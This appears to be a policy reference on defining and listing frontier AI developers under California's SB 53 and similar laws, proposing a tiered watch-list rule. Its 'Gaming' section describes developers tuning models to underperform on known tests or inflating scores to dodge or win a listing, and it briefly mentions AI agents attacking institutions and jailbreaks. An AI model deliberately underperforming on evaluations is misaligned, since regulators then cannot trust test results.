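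In its September analysis, the committee expected that the Department might go beyond compute and revenue and recommend criteria based on what models can do. The state's own experts had also cautioned that tests based on company size "may inadvertently ignore key players", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). The Department probably can't recommend dropping the upper tier's resource test altogether, because under the statute that tier is meant to apply to well-resourced developers. But capital is also a resource, so the Department could recommend counting capital or spending alongside revenue.

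The California Department of Technology doesn't appear to have published its first report. In August 2026, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, showed nothing filed, and no report seems to have followed by early December, though the deadline had not passed. The Department stopped accepting public input on 1 June 2026, so nobody could use its form to comment on Kimi K3, which was released in July.

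Even a prompt report would take time to change the law. If the Legislature acted on it in 2027, an ordinary bill would take effect on 1 January 2028, 19 months after public input closed. An urgency bill could take effect at once, but it needs a two-thirds majority. The Legislature can also ignore the recommendations. The Reason Foundation, which approves of the law's narrow scope, is not sure the Department can persuade it to act.

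A federal law could make the definition harder to change, because the Department has to align it with federal law where possible. Maldonado reports that the draft Great American AI Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, uses the same training threshold as California. If Congress passed the bill in that form, the Department would have to show that a different threshold served the state law's purposes better.

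### A faster review after the attacks

California has moved faster when events forced it to. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Newsom convened four experts in autumn 2026, after AI agents attacked governments, banks and private companies that year. The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November and are separate from the Department of Technology's review, which had begun months earlier.

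*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations, which include state safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing during training and before release, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. If the Legislature applied the standards to every developer, a newcomer would have to meet them whether or not it counted as a frontier lab. The definition of a frontier lab would still matter for any duty that lawmakers limited to the most powerful models, and CalMatters reports that the duty to demonstrate a shutdown would fall on developers of large AI systems.

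This case shows both the strength and the weakness of event triggers. The experts needed only a few weeks, but they started after the attacks. Their recommendations still need legislation, and lawmakers could not introduce new bills until 7 December.

A legislature can sometimes update a law quickly without a disaster to prompt it, but the update may not improve the definition. New York rewrote the RAISE Act three months after the governor signed it and nine months before it was due to take effect. The change made the law less able to catch efficient newcomers. Maldonado notes that the original version covered distilled models and the amendment removed them.

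### Why a developer might prefer a fixed definition

A fixed definition lets a company know its duties before it spends any money. A start-up planning a four-month training run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP can see that the American state laws won't treat it as a frontier developer, and can use that to decide whether to hire compliance staff. If a regulator could lower the threshold halfway through the run, the company might acquire new duties for a decision it had already made. Large companies can adapt to such a change more easily than small ones, so a moving definition could hurt the newcomers it is supposed to classify accurately.

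Under a rolling definition, a developer can anticipate next year's threshold but doesn't know how well its own model will score, because it can't choose a benchmark result the way it chooses its training compute.

Stability also makes it easier for states to use the same definition, as California, New York and Illinois have done. The Reason Foundation warns that compliance would become harder if more states adopted their own definitions. California could cause the same problem if it changed its figures and the other states did not.

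There is also a political argument for leaving the definition to elected legislators. A regulator who can bring companies under a law can usually exempt them too, and companies would have a strong reason to lobby for exemptions each year. Such changes are slower and more visible when legislators have to make them. The July version of SB 53 addressed part of this concern by barring the Attorney General from adding small or lagging developers, but it would have done less to stop an Attorney General who wanted to cover too few.

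These are good reasons to give notice of a change, but not to keep the same number for years. A law could apply the definition in force when a training run began, and require each new definition to be announced some months in advance. The start-up would then be safe from surprises, and the lag would be short and predictable. Some early choices may be hard to reverse in any case. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, includes which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape for years how California manages AI risks.

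The case for a fixed list is much weaker for scorecards and datasets. They impose no legal duties, so a company doesn't need a year's warning before someone grades it or records its model.

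## How should the criteria be weighed against each other?

List-keepers should use independent tests of capability to decide whether a newcomer goes on a frontier list. They should use training compute, money and a company's own claims only to choose which companies to test. The strength of evidence they need depends on how harmful it would be to wrongly include or omit a company. Fairly thin evidence is enough for adding a company to a scorecard, but applying a law with expensive duties requires much better evidence.

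### What wrong inclusion costs

The available estimates mostly count hours of paperwork. Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the department expected this to take a total of 5,000 hours a year for at most 15 companies. That averages about 333 hours per company if 15 report, or 1,000 if five do. Three trade groups told the department that the total was much too low.

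The only estimates of the work needed to comply with New York's RAISE Act come from language models. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Rinehart, a critic of the bill, asked leading models to read it and estimate the work for one frontier developer. They gave 1,070–2,810 hours for the first year and 280–1,600 for each later year. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the first year's work would equal roughly half to one and a half full-time jobs. The bill at that time required outside audits, which the final law doesn't. Rinehart thinks the wide range shows that the law's costs were unpredictable, but the range may be wide only because language models are bad at estimating them.

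Even the highest estimate of the paperwork, 2,810 hours, would cost little compared with a frontier model. At $100.61 an hour, a lawyer's wage that Rinehart takes from a Californian government study, it comes to about $283,000. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on California's bill, puts a training run at the American threshold in the high tens of millions of dollars, so the paperwork would cost less than 0.5% of that. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the same argument in general terms and adds that companies with a lot of compute can usually afford the cost of scrutiny.

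This comparison assumes that the company is building frontier models. A company included by mistake may be a ten-person firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model on a budget of $2 million a year, and $283,000 is 14% of its annual budget. Brundage and colleagues warn that small start-ups without the capacity for even a light audit might decide not to launch products, a loss that a count of hours leaves out. Including such companies also takes up auditors' time, and Brundage and colleagues worry that too much demand would encourage auditors to "churn out" poor work.

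Start-up investors add that heavy rules protect the leading companies. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argue that large platforms can absorb compliance costs that would take money away from a start-up's product, which makes the market more concentrated. They write for a16z, an investor in Safe Superintelligence, so they have an obvious interest. But *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) raises the same concern about badly scoped regulation. Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, also complains about states' conflicting requirements in its *Startup News Digest 06/26/26* (2026) and asks Congress for a single federal framework.

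Appenzeller and Perault want lawmakers to use revenue instead of compute or training cost. Their best example is a small model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on the output of a larger DeepSeek model. They estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000, while all the research behind the models cost close to $1 billion. A law based on training cost would have to choose between these figures. This is a strong objection to cost thresholds, but revenue only measures whether a company can afford the duties, and a company with no sales can still have a dangerous model. The revenue thresholds they cite range from $5 million in a Colorado proposal, which they consider far too low, to $100 billion in a Texas one.

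### What wrong exclusion costs

A law that wrongly excludes a capable developer can't make it report incidents or explain how it handles risks. If an industry body excludes the developer, each side loses information. Members of the Frontier Model Forum warn one another about jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), likely attackers and newly discovered dangerous capabilities. A newcomer outside the Forum may learn of a jailbreak only when somebody uses it on the newcomer's model, and the members don't hear about attacks the newcomer has seen.

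These losses are much harder to estimate in dollars than paperwork costs, but a break-even calculation gives a sense of scale. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion in property damage. Full duties that cost a company $283,000 a year would break even if they reduced the yearly chance of a $1 billion incident by about 1 in 3,500. Nobody has shown that the duties achieve this. A reduction that small seems plausible for a frontier lab, but a company whose model can't do anything dangerous would spend the money without reducing any risk.

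Safety groups have generally preferred to risk including too many developers. The sponsors of SB 53 were Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, according to the Assembly committee's July 2025 analysis. The version before the committee relied on the 10^26 FLOP threshold alone. *SB 53 FAQs* defended this, arguing that early-stage start-ups can't afford a training run that large. The committee still proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", and the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill anyway.

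The explainer has the better argument about who needs protection, because a company that can pay tens of millions of dollars for one training run can also pay for a compliance officer. The revenue test therefore mostly spares well-funded companies with few sales. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) concludes that neither California's law nor New York's applies to small developers, but the lower tier of each law has no revenue minimum.

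### How sure is sure enough?

A list-keeper can turn these costs into a rule. Let p be the probability that a company belongs on the list, L_in the loss from wrongly including it and L_out the loss from wrongly leaving it out. Admitting the company is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × L_in. Leaving it out has an expected loss of p × L_out. Admission is the better choice when

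(1 − p) × L_in < p × L_out

Adding p × L_in to both sides gives L_in < p × (L_in + L_out), so the list-keeper should admit the company when

p > L_in / (L_in + L_out)

Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so nobody has to express them in dollars. The ratios below are illustrative, not estimates.

| Decision | L_in to L_out | Admit when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the company on a public scorecard | 1 to 9 | 10% |
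| Require it to report serious incidents | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Impose a costly legal duty, such as a yearly audit | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Give it other companies' confidential threat information | 3 to 1 | 75% |

A one-in-ten chance that a developer is a leading lab is enough to justify grading it, because an unnecessary grade takes some staff time, while a missing one leaves the public uninformed about a leading lab. An unnecessary audit may do about as much harm as a missing one, so the threshold for auditing would be 50%. An industry body should require a higher probability before admitting a developer if a careless member could leak what other members share.

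The rule also explains why people can agree about a company and still disagree about listing it. Suppose everyone thinks there is a 30% chance that a start-up belongs on the list. A safety campaigner who considers wrong exclusion nine times as bad as wrong inclusion needs only a 10% chance, and will include it. An investor who considers wrong inclusion four times as bad as wrong exclusion needs an 80% chance, and will leave it out. More benchmark results would bring them to the same decision only if their shared estimate fell below 10% or rose above 80%.

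If a company has a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the published 90% interval gives a rough value for p. Thinking Machines' best model was 0.2 points above the 12-month capability bar in early September 2026, so p was around 50%. That was easily enough to include the company in a scorecard, but it may not have been enough to impose a burdensome duty. Moonshot's whole interval was above the bar, which puts p at 95% or more. These values overstate the certainty because the interval covers only the measurement error on one index and leaves out the chance that the index measures the wrong thing.

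Safe Superintelligence has no score to start from. FutureSearch forecasts a 10% chance that it will have a top-five model by November 2027, so p must be below 10% today on that strict standard, though it could be higher on the looser 12-month standard.

The list-keeper can also test the company before deciding. For the costly duty, suppose that either mistake causes a loss of 1, and that a test settles the question at a loss of 0.1, including the harm from the delay. If p is the probability that the company belongs on the list, the expected loss is 1 − p from admitting it at once and p from leaving it out, so testing is the best choice whenever p is between 10% and 90%. Most newcomers are probably in that range, which is the main reason for a law to have a watch list. A watch list is less useful for a scorecard, because collecting the evidence is most of the work of grading a company.

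### What California's experts advised

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is the fullest official discussion of how to choose a threshold. It sorts thresholds into four types by what they measure and finds a problem with each.

| What the threshold measures | Possible use in AI | Similar rule elsewhere | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Workplaces with at most 10 employees are exempt from some injury records | Can miss small companies with influential models |
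| The cost | Training compute | Factories need a permit above 100 or 250 tons of pollution a year | Soon out of date; doesn't account for how people use the model |
| The model | Score on finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | Online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU get extra scrutiny | Developers of open models may not know who uses them |

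The report warns most strongly about using company size as a criterion. It cites DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build a highly influential and potentially risky model, and notes that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may be small by conventional measures such as headcount. Because a size threshold counts the whole business, it can also include a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI.

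The report advises against using compute alone and suggests that, if lawmakers use it at all, it may work best as a first filter that is easy to apply. It describes tests of dangerous capabilities and measures of real-world impact as more promising for safety policy, although both need more work on measurement before they can be used.

A month after the report came out, the Assembly committee proposed adding a company-level revenue test to SB 53, which had relied on compute alone. This appears to go against the experts' advice. They had accepted exemptions meant to protect start-ups, but the bill's heavier duties address catastrophic risk, and revenue is the kind of measure they warned against using for that purpose.

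### All criteria, any criterion or a weighted score?

Existing laws and bills combine criteria in different ways. California's upper tier requires both high compute and high revenue. The EU accepts either high compute or a decision by the Commission. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a Michigan bill that would cover a developer only if it had spent over $5 million on compute for a model and over $100 million on compute for all its models in the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the aim is to cover cheap models produced by expensive research programmes, such as DeepSeek's R1.

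Brundage and colleagues raise the possibility of an audit scheme with several thresholds, each sufficient by itself. One would measure general capability and the others specific dangers, so the scheme could cover a model that is weak overall but very good at something harmful. They also suggest that regulators with technical knowledge could quickly exempt companies that don't need an audit, to limit the burden on them.

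Requiring developers to meet every criterion wrongly excludes more frontier labs with each criterion added. Suppose there are four tests, and each correctly passes a real frontier lab 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the lab passes all four only 66% of the time (0.9^4 ≈ 0.66). Accepting developers that meet any one criterion wrongly includes more ordinary companies instead. If each test wrongly passes an ordinary company 10% of the time, 34% of ordinary companies pass at least one. Real errors overlap, since a rich company also tends to have a lot of compute, so both effects would be smaller in practice.

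Four labs show how this works in practice. A lab passes on capability if its model beats the best model from a year earlier, on compute if training one of its known models took more than 10^25 FLOP, on funding if it has at least $1 billion in backing, and on releases if outsiders have tested one of its models. The assessments are as of early December 2026.

| Lab | Capability | Compute | Money | Releases |
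|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | Probably | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | No, on its last score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thinking Machines | No, since October | Narrowly | Yes | Yes |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | No |

The next table counts Xiaomi's "probably" as a pass and gives no credit for unknowns. The first weighted score gives 50 points for capability, 20 each for compute and releases, and 10 for money. The second gives 25 points for each of the four criteria. Both have a pass mark of 60.

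| Lab | All criteria | Any criterion | Capability-heavy score | Equal-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | Out | In | 80, in | 75, in |
| Mistral | Out | In | 50, out | 75, in |
| Thinking Machines | Out | In | 50, out | 75, in |
| Safe Superintelligence | Out | In | 10, out | 25, out |

The all-criteria rule leaves out Xiaomi only because nobody has published its training compute. It would also leave out DeepSeek if DeepSeek's newer models took as little compute as V3. The any-criterion rule admits Safe Superintelligence on money alone, and would admit the oil company Aramco for one large training run.

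The weighted scores depend on weights that nobody can justify precisely. With equal weights, Mistral and Thinking Machines qualify although neither has a current score above the capability bar. A weighted score also counts the same advantage more than once, because money buys compute. And it lets a company make up for a weak model with a long release record, which makes no sense if the list is meant to identify the developers of the best models.

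The criteria measure different things, so they should not be added together. Compute and money show whether a company could have a frontier model, while an independent test shows whether it has one. Someone keeping a list of frontier labs can examine every company that meets at least one criterion, then decide which to include based on the capability of their models.

### A tiered rule

The following rule is this reference's own synthesis. No government or industry body uses it, and its numbers are starting points that anyone keeping a list of frontier labs should adjust. It applies only to companies that train general-purpose models themselves or substantially extend someone else's.

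A company goes on the **watch list** when any one of these happens:

- benchmark results, including its own, put one of its models near or above the 12-month bar
- it completes or plans a training run above 10^25 FLOP
- it raises $1 billion for general-purpose AI, or plans to spend that much on it in a year
- one of its models causes a serious incident, or shows a specific dangerous skill that the list-keeper has named in advance.

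A company gets a **full listing** when an independent tester finds that the whole 90% interval for at least one of its released models is above the 12-month bar.

Leaving the list takes longer than joining it, so that a company doesn't move on and off with every release. A company returns to the watch list when its best model's entire interval has been below the bar for 12 months. It leaves the watch list after 12 months without meeting any of the four conditions, or 12 months after it stops building general-purpose models. The list-keeper checks the names every quarter and after any major release. It reviews the criteria once a year and gives six months' notice of changes.

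DeepSeek, for example, would have a full listing even if it had used very little compute, because the whole interval for its V4 Pro was above the bar in August 2026. The bar will pass the top of that interval, 157.2, on 5 March 2027. If DeepSeek released nothing better, it would return to the watch list in March 2028.

Thinking Machines would never have had a full listing. It would have gone on the watch list in July 2026, when the bottom of Inkling-Small's interval was 0.3 points below the bar, and stayed there. Its compute and funding also qualify it for the watch list. Mistral would be on the list because of its compute, at least until someone scores Mistral Large 4, and Safe Superintelligence would be on it because of its funding. Xiaomi would have joined the watch list in September at the latest, and would move to a full listing if a test with a published margin of error confirmed its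 good score.

The consequences of each tier depend on the list. A scorecard or dataset can include both tiers and mark which companies have passed the capability test. An industry body could send urgent warnings about jailbreaks to companies on the watch list and reserve confidential details for members. Under a law, a company on the watch list would have to name a contact and report its compute and AI spending every quarter. If it was on the watch list for a dangerous skill, it would also have to take precautions against that skill. Full duties would start 90 days after a full listing, except for incident reporting, which would start at once. Duties concerning a particular model should last as long as the company offers it.

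### Gaming

A company that wants to avoid legal duties can understate its compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU, the United States under Biden's executive order and the UK all relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them or find undisclosed runs. The tiered rule would have the same weakness if compute were the only criterion for its watch list. But to stay off the list, a company would have to hide its compute, funding and results. Funding and results are hard to hide if it needs investors and customers. The rule should also count affiliates together, as California's law does.

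The capability test alone decides whether a developer moves from the watch list to a full listing, so it is the obvious criterion to game. A developer that wants to avoid a listing could tune its model to do badly on well-known tests or refuse to let outsiders try it. Unpublished questions make such tuning less effective, and poor scores would also lose the developer sales. If the developer refuses access, a regulator would need a legal right to test private models. A developer that wants the prestige of a listing might inflate its scores, so its own results can put it on the watch list but can't earn it a full listing.

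### Missing data

The California report describes an earlier AI law in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them. Many concluded that it didn't, and the law had little effect. The tiered rule therefore leaves the classification to the list-keeper, who should arrange a test within 90 days of putting a company on the watch list. In a legal scheme, the regulator could presume that a company that refuses to cooperate belongs in the upper tier until a test shows otherwise. That presumption would be too harsh for a scorecard, which can publish "unknown" instead.

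Some gaps would remain. An American regulator can't easily make a Chinese company answer questions, although it can test any model with open weights. A small team with little money could build a narrow but dangerous model that meets none of the conditions until someone tests it or it causes harm.

A watch list also needs staff. Of the newer Western developers that recently raised $1 billion or more in a single round, at most ten build general-purpose models. A small team can test ten companies, but lower thresholds for funding or compute could quickly add more than it can follow.

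### Abrupt burdens at the boundary

A threshold adds duties all at once, even though risk rises gradually. The host of a Lawfare podcast says a start-up may hold back its growth to stay below a threshold, and Perault agrees. LawAI, a legal research institute, says in its comments on the draft California report that this kind of problem isn't specific to AI. Few characteristics change suddenly at a particular number, but governments still use thresholds because they keep rules narrow and proportionate.

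The watch list makes the jump to full duties smaller. If its quarterly reports took a total of 333 hours a year, as the Commerce Department expected for its own proposal, they would cost about $34,000 at a lawyer's wage. Full duties could still take eight times as long, by Rinehart's highest estimate. The 90-day delay gives the company time to prepare, and companies that already report their compute and spending will have done some of the work.

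A small company with an excellent model would still face the full duties. This is intentional, because the model is as dangerous as it would be if a large company had built it. The depth of the checks can vary, though. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit and recommend the lightest for frontier developers in general and a more demanding one for those closest to the state of the art. A newcomer that only just qualifies could start with the lightest audit and move up if its next model catches up with the leaders.
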